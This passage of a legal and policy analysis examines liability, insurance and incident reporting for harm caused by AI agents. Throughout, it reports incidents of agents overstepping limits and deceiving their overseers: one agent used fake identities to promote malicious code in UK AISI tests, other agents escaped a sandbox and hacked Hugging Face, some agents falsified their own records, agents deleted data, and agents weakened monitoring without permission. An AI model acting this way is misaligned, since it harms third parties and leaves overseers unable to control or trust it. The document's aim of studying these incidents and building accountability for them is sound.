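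The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) warned that the state could lose access to the most advanced models. It also argued that a developer can see little of how its model is used, and that deployers are often best placed to manage the risk. The PocketOS case partly supports this, since Anthropic had no control over where the company kept its tokens. But companies can divide the cost of accidents by contract. A developer could charge more for an agent with permission to delete data, or require the deployer to keep backups. Kahn suggests that liability could also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a developer that has to pay for accidents anyway may prefer to run the service itself.

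*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), by the internet trade association NetChoice, argues that AI outputs are "impossible to fully predict" and contrasts them with a defective brake pad. Unpredictability is a weak reason to leave the loss with a bystander, who can predict an agent's behaviour even less well than the developer can. A developer that knows how often its agent fails can set money aside without knowing which run will go wrong. The objection is stronger when the harm is of an entirely new kind, because liability can't encourage precautions that nobody has thought of.

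Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a stronger complaint because they may earn nothing from a copy and can't monitor, update or withdraw it. The 2025 Rhode Island bill would still have held them liable for lightly modified copies, though its $100 million threshold would have spared universities and most small companies. H 8052 has no threshold and counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so it could reach a student who adapts a model and posts it online. But a developer that can't recall a dangerous model has more reason to test it before release. A threshold based on cost, as in the 2025 bill, seems a better compromise than exempting open models.

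Strict liability also fails when the company cannot pay. If the hosting firm has only $1 million, a $5 million loss costs it no more than that, so the expected cost of a run falls from $10,000 to

0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000,

and the $7,000 run goes ahead after all. Strict liability can even lead to less care than negligence. If the firm has $2.2 million, the check lowers its expected payments under strict liability by 0.008 × $2,200,000 = $17,600, which is less than the $20,000 it costs. Under negligence the check removes the firm's liability altogether and saves it $22,000, so the firm buys it. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, if insurers are willing to sell it.

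Other critics worry that users and victims will become careless if the developer always pays. Comparative fault can reduce the award to a victim who kept no backup. H 8052 treats careless users more crudely, barring the whole claim if the agent's conduct resulted from the user's negligence. Dividing the loss by percentages, as the Tesla jury did, would give both the developer and the user a reason to take care.

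It is also hard to say what a reasonable human would have done in an agent's place. An agent may read ten thousand files in a minute and then miss a warning that any clerk would notice. A court that compares it with a technician who had one minute to do the job would excuse almost any mistake, while a court that gives the technician unlimited time would expect the agent to have checked everything. The second comparison seems fairer when the deployer chose the agent for its speed. There may be no human standard for tasks no person could do, such as co-ordinating thousands of machines at once. As agents improve, the human standard may also become too lenient, and a court might do better to compare an agent with other agents.

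### The federal position

The Trump administration has supported liability for AI developers while opposing most new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks want to rely on existing law, although Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

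Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and allow claims against both developers and deployers. It would also restrict unconscionable limits on liability, which might help a customer in PocketOS's position. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claimant could rely on a reasonable alternative design or show that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but most claimants would still have to prove a defect.

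Hawley returned to the subject after the hacking incidents of 2026, arguing at a Senate hearing on September 30 that people who recklessly make an agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room. His plan, as described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. The next day, Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill. Stanciuc describes its test as whether the developer put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Either way, the claimant has to show that a company behaved badly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators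 to adopt strict liability instead.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took up that idea a week later in her draft CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the federal proposals, this one would help Hugging Face most, because OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had tested carefully. Congress had passed none of these measures by mid-October.

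Other federal proposals could block state laws like Rhode Island's. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The ban would most obviously apply to a statute that names AI developers, as New York's bill does. A state court ruling that extended the old rules on dangerous activities to AI would be more likely to escape the ban, because those rules apply to everyone.

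In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would give developers a duty of care, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That could make disasters less likely, but a duty that only the government can enforce would not compensate the photographer. If the law cancelled her state's liability statute, she could end up with less protection than before.

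## How insurers classify harm by an AI agent

The photographer's right to compensation is worth little if the hosting firm cannot pay, and a small firm could usually pay a large claim only through insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, whoever was at fault. Without such a clause, cover usually depends on whether the harm was an accident from the company's standpoint. No one has to establish what the agent was trying to do in either case.

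### The generative AI exclusions

Commercial general liability insurance protects a business against claims by outsiders, such as a visitor who slips on a wet floor. Most American insurers base their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Those forms did not mention AI, so insurers covered losses involving AI like any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

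The Insurance Services Office (ISO) now offers three optional clauses. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work. Each excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which *Exclusion* (ISO, 2025) defines as a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including code. An agent that writes a delete command clearly fits this definition. A spam filter arguably fits too, since it responds to each message, though a policyholder could argue that the word "generative" must rule out some systems.

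The words "arising out of" may matter even more, because California courts generally require only a slight causal connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

The hosting firm might argue that the real cause was an employee who forgot to withdraw the agent's administrator rights. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down his pistol's trigger, and the gun went off and injured someone when he drove over a bump. California's Supreme Court held that his home insurance covered the injury despite an exclusion for vehicles, because filing the trigger was a separate act of negligence. The hosting firm's argument is weaker, since the administrator rights did no harm until the agent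 used them.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. A firm might lose its cover under that wording because the photographer blamed an agent, even if it later turned out that a technician had deleted her folder.

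### How widely insurers have adopted them

Insurers generally file new policy forms with state regulators. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own versions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

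That title overstates what the count shows. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause in one state, but it doesn't show how many customers have the clause in their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

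The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Disputes are also likely over policies that don't mention AI, according to a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

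### When a deliberate act is an accident

Unless an AI exclusion is added, the standard form covers injury or damage from an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident. It does not cover harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The insured is the company that bought the policy, so someone else's deliberate act can still count as an accident.

The California Supreme Court case *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc.* (2018) arose after a student sued a construction company because an employee on a school building project had sexually abused her. The employee had acted deliberately, but the student accused the company only of carelessness in hiring and supervising him. The court held that this carelessness could be an occurrence under the company's insurance policy because, as the law firm Carlton Fields explains, the question was whether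 the company was negligent, not what the employee intended.

By the same reasoning, the deletion could count as an accident for the hosting firm even if the agent had read the photographer's name and deleted her folder anyway.

A ruling in February 2026 took a narrower view of accidents. Several thousand lawsuits accuse Meta of harming children through Facebook and Instagram. Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence. He first found that the complaints described only deliberate conduct, because they alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement. He then found that no independent and unforeseen event had caused the harm. Some plaintiffs had called Meta's conduct negligent, but that did not change the outcome.

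In March a jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, but the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) explains that a company can be liable for negligence even when its insurance against accidents does not cover the claim. Meta appealed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that such lawsuits could cost social media companies up to $400 billion.

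Google is in a similar dispute with AIG, but Google sued first, in California. In September a Delaware court put AIG's later case on hold (Santiago, 2026, *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*). A California court may therefore get to decide whether it agrees with Rennie's reading of California law.

Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* presents a worry of policyholders' lawyers. Companies always release software deliberately, so if a deliberate release were enough to rule out an accident, liability insurance would cover little of what a software company does. Rennie's second question is meant to prevent that result, but it helps only if the harm was unforeseen.

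One of the cases he cites is closer to the photographer's. A woman hired contractors to cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. The court found no accident because the contractors had done what she wanted, though a slip of the chainsaw would have been an accident. The hosting firm's insurer could similarly argue that the firm got the clean-up it ordered. The firm has a good reply, which is that it never chose the photographer's folder, so the deletion is more like contractors cutting down trees in a garden nobody had mentioned.

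### What the company already knew

Earlier incidents weaken the argument that a deletion was an accident. Rennie also cites a case in which a builder laid carpet tiles on a floor despite knowing that moisture might damage it. The builder had underestimated the risk, but the court still treated the damage as the result of a known risk, not an accident.

Suppose the hosting firm's logs show two wrong deletions in 10,000 jobs. The chance that the next job goes wrong is about 0.02%, so the firm can say that it did not expect this deletion. But over another 10,000 jobs, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is

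1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The insurer can argue that the firm expected some deletions, even if it could not tell whose files would be lost. Meta made the opposite argument, citing an asbestos case that distinguished general awareness of a danger from knowledge that harm was practically certain. That distinction seems right for the hosting firm. Negligence always involves a foreseeable risk, so insurance against it would be nearly worthless if foreseeing a risk were the same as expecting the harm. A firm that had seen two wrong deletions in ten jobs would be much harder to defend.

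The firm could also lose its cover if it had concealed earlier deletions when it applied for the policy. Proof that managers knew about those deletions would strengthen the photographer's claim, but if it showed that they expected another one, the insurer could refuse to pay. If the firm has few assets, her lawyer may prefer to allege only carelessness.

### The photographer's loss under four policies

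The hosting firm's general liability policy would probably not cover the deleted archive, even without an AI exclusion. The standard form covers damage to tangible property and does not count electronic data as tangible. The AI exclusion would matter if the agent had caused physical damage. For example, if the agent had switched off a cooling system to save power and the heat had destroyed drives the photographer kept in the same building, the policy would normally cover the damage, but the exclusion would remove that cover.

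Cyber insurance covers data, but often only after a security failure or an unauthorised intrusion. Harm caused by an agent using permissions the firm gave it may not count as either. The policy might still pay to restore the firm's own files if it also covered accidental system failures. Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim under a cyber policy of its own, because outsiders' agents broke into its servers. After paying, its insurer could usually sue OpenAI in its place, and the dispute about fault would start again.

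Professional indemnity insurance (errors and omissions cover in the US) is the hosting firm's most promising option. It pays for financial losses caused by mistakes in professional work, even without physical damage. The law firm Fenwick says that technology versions of this insurance could cover liability for software errors. But the insurer might object that the firm was maintaining its own server, not providing a service. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) also reports that more of these policies now contain AI exclusions.

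The developer would hold the product liability insurance. The standard American form has the same limit to tangible property, and Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for products, CG 35 08, can remove the remaining coverage. European makers may have a different gap, because the EU's new directive makes them liable for destroying a consumer's private data, but a policy limited to physical damage would not pay for it.

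### How the labels change who pays

A finding of negligence usually triggers professional indemnity cover, because many of these policies insure against negligent acts, errors or omissions. A policy limited to negligence might not protect a developer that is strictly liable despite taking every precaution. Rhode Island's bill would therefore have created a liability that some developers' existing insurance might not cover.

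A finding that the agent was defective shifts attention from the hosting firm's insurer to the developer's. The hosting firm's insurer might prefer this finding because it could then try to recover some of its payment from the developer.

Misalignment is not a standard insurance category, but the diagnosed cause of the harm can affect whether it counts as an accident. If an engineer blames a forgotten internet connection, the loss resembles one caused by a chainsaw slipping. If the developer found a harmful tendency in tests but released the model anyway because customers liked it, an insurer could compare that choice to Meta's design decisions. If careful tests never revealed such a tendency, misalignment would support the argument that the harm was unexpected.

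Some legal claims cannot be insured, however the insurer classifies the harm. California generally bars insurers from covering or defending an unfair competition suit in which the attorney general seeks penalties, so OpenAI will probably have to pay for its own defence against that part of Bonta's case.

### Policies written for AI

When insurers began excluding hacking from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no comparable replacement for AI cover among admitted products, which state-licensed insurers sell on terms filed with regulators. Most alternatives come from specialists.

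Testudo, a start-up selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. According to Independent Agent, the policy covers defamation, data disclosure, injury, property damage and financial loss from AI errors. The injury and property damage cover applies to people who relied on or interacted with AI output. The photographer did neither, so she would have to claim for financial loss. Testudo also planned to exclude AI developers at first, on the grounds that errors and omissions policies already covered them.

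Armilla, another Lloyd's specialist, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single mistake is not enough. If an agent had always deleted the wrong folder in three jobs out of a thousand, the policy would not cover the loss of the photographer's folder, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

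Insurers also differ in how closely they examine the system. Testudo promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, links insurance for agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires an outside audit and repeated technical tests.

Audits can make companies safer as well as help insurers choose customers. The hosting firm's confirmation check would cost $20,000 and reduce expected losses by $40,000. If an insurer could verify that the check was in place, it might lower the premium by $30,000, and the firm would then gain by buying the check. Without verification, a fully insured firm has less reason to buy it. But if an audit finds wrong deletions and the firm does nothing, both the insurer and the photographer can use the report against the firm.

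### Why agents are hard to price

An insurer prices car accidents from millions of past claims. For agents it has very few. If 1,000 customers go a year without a claim, the true annual rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For a $5 million loss, the expected cost per customer could be anywhere from almost nothing to

0.003 × $5,000,000 = $15,000.

Waiting for more claims data helps insurers less with AI agents than with cars, because developers replace their models every few months. Insurers can run an agent thousands of times in simulation to estimate how often it fails, but they can't use those runs to predict what a court will award. Public incident reports vary too much in quality to make up for the lack of claims data.

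Many customers also rely on the same model. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely see more than 130. Suppose instead that the whole risk comes from one fault in a shared model, which appears on average once a century and costs every customer $100,000 at once. The average annual cost is still $10 million, but a year in which the fault appears costs $1 billion. If investors charge 5% a year to keep that sum available, the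 insurer must pay them $50 million a year. The annual premium per customer rises from about $1,000 to about $6,000, before the insurer's other costs.

The actual risk lies between those extremes, because customers give their agents different permissions and don't all install an update on the same day. An insurer can reduce the risk further by covering customers who use different models and capping its total payout.

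A shared fault also raises the question of how many occurrences there were. Suppose a developer's update causes its agents to make deletions that cost 1,000 customers $8,000 each. The developer's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each occurrence. If the update was one occurrence, the insurer pays $1 million. If each deletion was a separate occurrence, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Most American courts count causes rather than injuries, which favours a single occurrence here, but the insurer could reply that each agent acted on a different instruction. If each customer had lost $500,000, the developer would instead argue for separate occurrences, so that a separate limit applied to each deletion, and the insurer would argue for one.

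## How incident databases record intent and cause

Incident databases are structured collections of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Insurers that lack claims data can search them, as can lawyers looking for earlier accidents like their client's. The databases are useful for establishing that something happened, but much less useful for establishing why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the main public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which seldom include an agent's logs or chain of thought.

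### Incident 1633

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the British tests of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to promote malicious code. The editors hedged almost every claim in the three-sentence description, writing that AI agents "reportedly" took 19 unsanctioned actions, many "allegedly" involving attempts to deceive real developers. But UK AISI, which ran the tests, had published the same count as its own finding. The hedges seem to be a house style, so readers can't use them to judge how strong the evidence is.

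The description ends with a note that no real-world harm was found. Yet the field for affected parties lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as people the system allegedly "harmed", probably because the form has no separate field for the people an agent targeted. A claimant who cited the entry as proof of injury would have to explain the contradiction. The list of implicated AI systems also includes GitHub and "supply chains", which are not AI systems.

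The entry has no field for the agent's reasons. Its fields hold names, dates and links to four reports, so an editor who wanted to record a motive would have to put it in the description. Leaving out the motive was sensible here, because AISI was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The link to AISI's technical report is probably the most valuable part of the entry for a lawyer.

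### Classifying the same incident three ways

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, sorts causes by entity (human or AI), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). A harm is intentional if it was the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. Each field also has an "other" category for unclear cases. Of the risks in the original collection, 35% were intentional, 37% were unintentional, and the rest, more than a quarter, were neither. Those figures describe risks that researchers had written about, not actual incidents.

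The AI Incident Database's taxonomy of goals, methods and failures records what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each answer as known or potential and attach the passage that supports it, which makes it easier to tell evidence from guesswork. Another taxonomy in the database records whether anyone designed the system to do harm, and the answer is no for an agent meant to clear a disk or retrieve a flag.

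The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. It builds on a distinction between incidents and hazards, which Ezell and colleagues quote. An *incident* occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of certain legal rights. A *hazard* is something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

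Two careful coders could classify the British case differently under all three schemes:

| Scheme and field | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, entity | AI, because the agent chose to attack | Human, because AISI gave it open internet access |
| MIT, intent | Intentional, because the attack served the agent's goal | Unintentional, because AISI did not expect it |
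| MIT, timing | Before deployment, because this was a test | After deployment, because AISI was running a finished model |
| AI Incident Database, failure | The model used means that nobody wanted | The set-up gave the model unsafe access |
| OECD, type of event | Hazard, because AISI found no real-world harm | Incident, if the attack breached the maintainer's legal rights |

The disagreement about intent is mostly about whose intent the coder is recording. "AI, intentional" and "human, unintentional" can both be true of the same attack. Neither label would establish intent in tort law, where intent depends on what a person wanted or knew.

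The OECD's automated monitor shows how unreliable such labels can be. In its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AI-written summary of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases reports "cybersecurity breaches", but the AI-written explanation below classifies the event as a hazard because the article described no realised harm.

Agreement between coders can also look better than it is. Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 incidents unintentional and 20 intentional, and they agree on 74. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about

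0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these coders agreed only slightly more often than if they had guessed. An expert who wants a court to rely on a database's intent labels should be able to report a similar measure of agreement for those labels.

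METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes state of mind in its scoring. Each of its 44 entries has one score for "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and another for deception. METR places each incident in one of four tiers, according to how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores it within the tier. Seven of the incidents came from a document about Opus 4.7. The scores are useful for comparing severity, but a lawyer should not present one as a finding that an agent knew something. METR acknowledges that limited public information makes many incidents harder to grade and interpret.

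*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned. Researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A database entry that records only the action therefore cannot establish whether the model was misaligned.

### What companies must report

Official reporting systems could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to disclose information they would not volunteer. But under most of these systems, whether an incident must be reported depends on how much harm occurred, and the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of that approach.

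California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill put the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm caused by the attack on Hugging Face.

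KQED's further claim that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is less clear. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. Some agents falsified their own records, so OpenAI arguably had to report the incident. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

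State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, but have since called for strengthening SB 53. New York and Illinois have also passed reporting laws. However, LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that none of the three states specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

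No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. These rules may apply to the company an agent breaks into but not to the developer that launched the agent.

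In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But the detailed incident practices that federal agencies published that month were voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

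### The European and road-safety systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for the most severe or widespread cases, according to the guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*.

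According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough for a provider to report an incident, and the provider can send an incomplete report first and investigate afterwards. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. That rule would help anyone who later needed to re-run the agent.

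Article 73 will have little practical effect until the duties for high-risk systems apply. An amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A separate duty under Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

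Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system like Tesla's Autopilot, was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash. A similar rule for agents might require a report whenever an agent deleted data or entered a system outside its task. This would produce many trivial reports, but companies would have less room to avoid reporting by deciding that an event wasn't an incident.

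### Notice, foreseeability and missing rates

In a lawsuit, an incident record is most useful as evidence that the developer had notice of the risk. The photographer could use it for that purpose without proving every detail in it. If she wanted to prove that earlier deletions had happened as described, the hearsay rule could exclude entries based on news articles. An internal incident report would be stronger evidence of notice because it would show what the developer actually knew.

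American courts generally require earlier accidents to be substantially similar to the one in dispute, though they often relax this requirement when the claimant uses them only to show that the defendant had notice of the danger. Incident databases are a poor guide to similarity. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A broad taxonomy could put both in the same category. The automatic suggestions beside Incident 1633 are worse and include a 2014 case in which a robot killed a worker at a German car plant. The incident chosen by the editors, in which a Meta model reportedly attacked a real service during a test, is far more relevant.

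Records cannot show how often agents fail, because the number of entries depends on three things:

entries = runs × failure rate × share of failures published.

Suppose developer A's agents fail in 1 of every 10,000 runs and developer B's fail in 1 of every 2,000. If A's agents complete a million runs and B's complete 200,000, each developer has 100 failures. If A publishes 20% of its failures and B publishes 2%, the database holds 20 entries for A and 2 for B, although B's agents fail five times as often.

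Publication is very uneven. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's own documents and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. A sudden increase in entries can also mean that people have started looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

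AISI's account gives the total numbers of runs, which Incident 1633 omits. Mythos 5's nine runs were out of 43 (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the five other models combined. These rates are usable only for one hacking exercise with the usual filters off.

Researchers can sample sessions of ordinary work whether or not anything went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a study that used detailed automated judges on 8,600 transcripts. In the public part of the sample, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. That figure would be more useful to an insurer than a count of news stories, although it measures misbehaviour rather than loss.

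### What an investigation would need

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to find out why an agent caused harm. They divide the causes into system factors (such as training and the software around the model), contextual factors (such as the task and the agent's tools) and cognitive errors. A cognitive error can occur when the agent observes something, interprets it, decides what to do or carries out the decision. Ezell and colleagues use these categories of error to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

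In the British case, the system factors might include whatever in training made Mythos 5 so persistent. The contextual factors include open internet access and a faulty prompt. The cognitive error is still disputed. The agent may have failed to understand the situation, taking the maintainer for part of a simulation, or it may have recognised a real person and made a bad decision to attack anyway. In a human, this would be roughly the difference between a mistake and deliberate wrongdoing, so this classification is much more useful to a lawyer than a single box marked "intentional".

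An investigator needs good records to tell the two apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports identify the exact model version and the tools the agent had, with sensitive logs redacted. Developers and deployers should keep the full inputs, outputs and reasoning for investigators, along with records of changes to the system. Short storage periods could leave investigators without these records. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if the photographer had opened her folder six weeks after the deletion, the developer's copy of the log might have been gone.

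On July 28, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Investigators would ask whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work.

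A full investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, researchers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. The investigators agreed its scope with OpenAI and had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

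### The air-accident model

Under the international rules for air-accident inquiries, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can take control of the wreckage and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers may send engineers to help, but not lawyers or insurers. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's report in a suit for damages, though they can generally use the factual records its investigators compile.

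Such an inquiry can name several causes without assigning each a percentage of fault, which the Tesla jury had to do. Aviation investigators often use a scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe, with levels for unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the wider organisation. In the British case, the unsafe act was the attack on the project. Open internet access was a condition behind it, the lack of live monitoring was a failure of supervision, and AISI's slowness to revisit its internet policy was an organisational failure. A court would still have to decide which of these breached a duty to someone.

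The main argument for separating causes from blame is that people speak more freely when their answers won't be used to sue them. GovAI's brief recommends trying a similar approach for AI by legally protecting companies that report early and candidly. Pilots already have limited protection of this kind, since those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The brief also recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those in training and internal testing, and independent investigations of the serious ones.

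Injured people have reason to worry if such protection applies to evidence as well as penalties. The photographer needs the agent's logs, its test results and a working copy of the model more than she needs an official opinion on why it deleted her archive. The American aviation rule is a reasonable compromise because it withholds the board's conclusions from the jury but leaves the facts available. For AI, that compromise would work only if the law also required developers to preserve the model.
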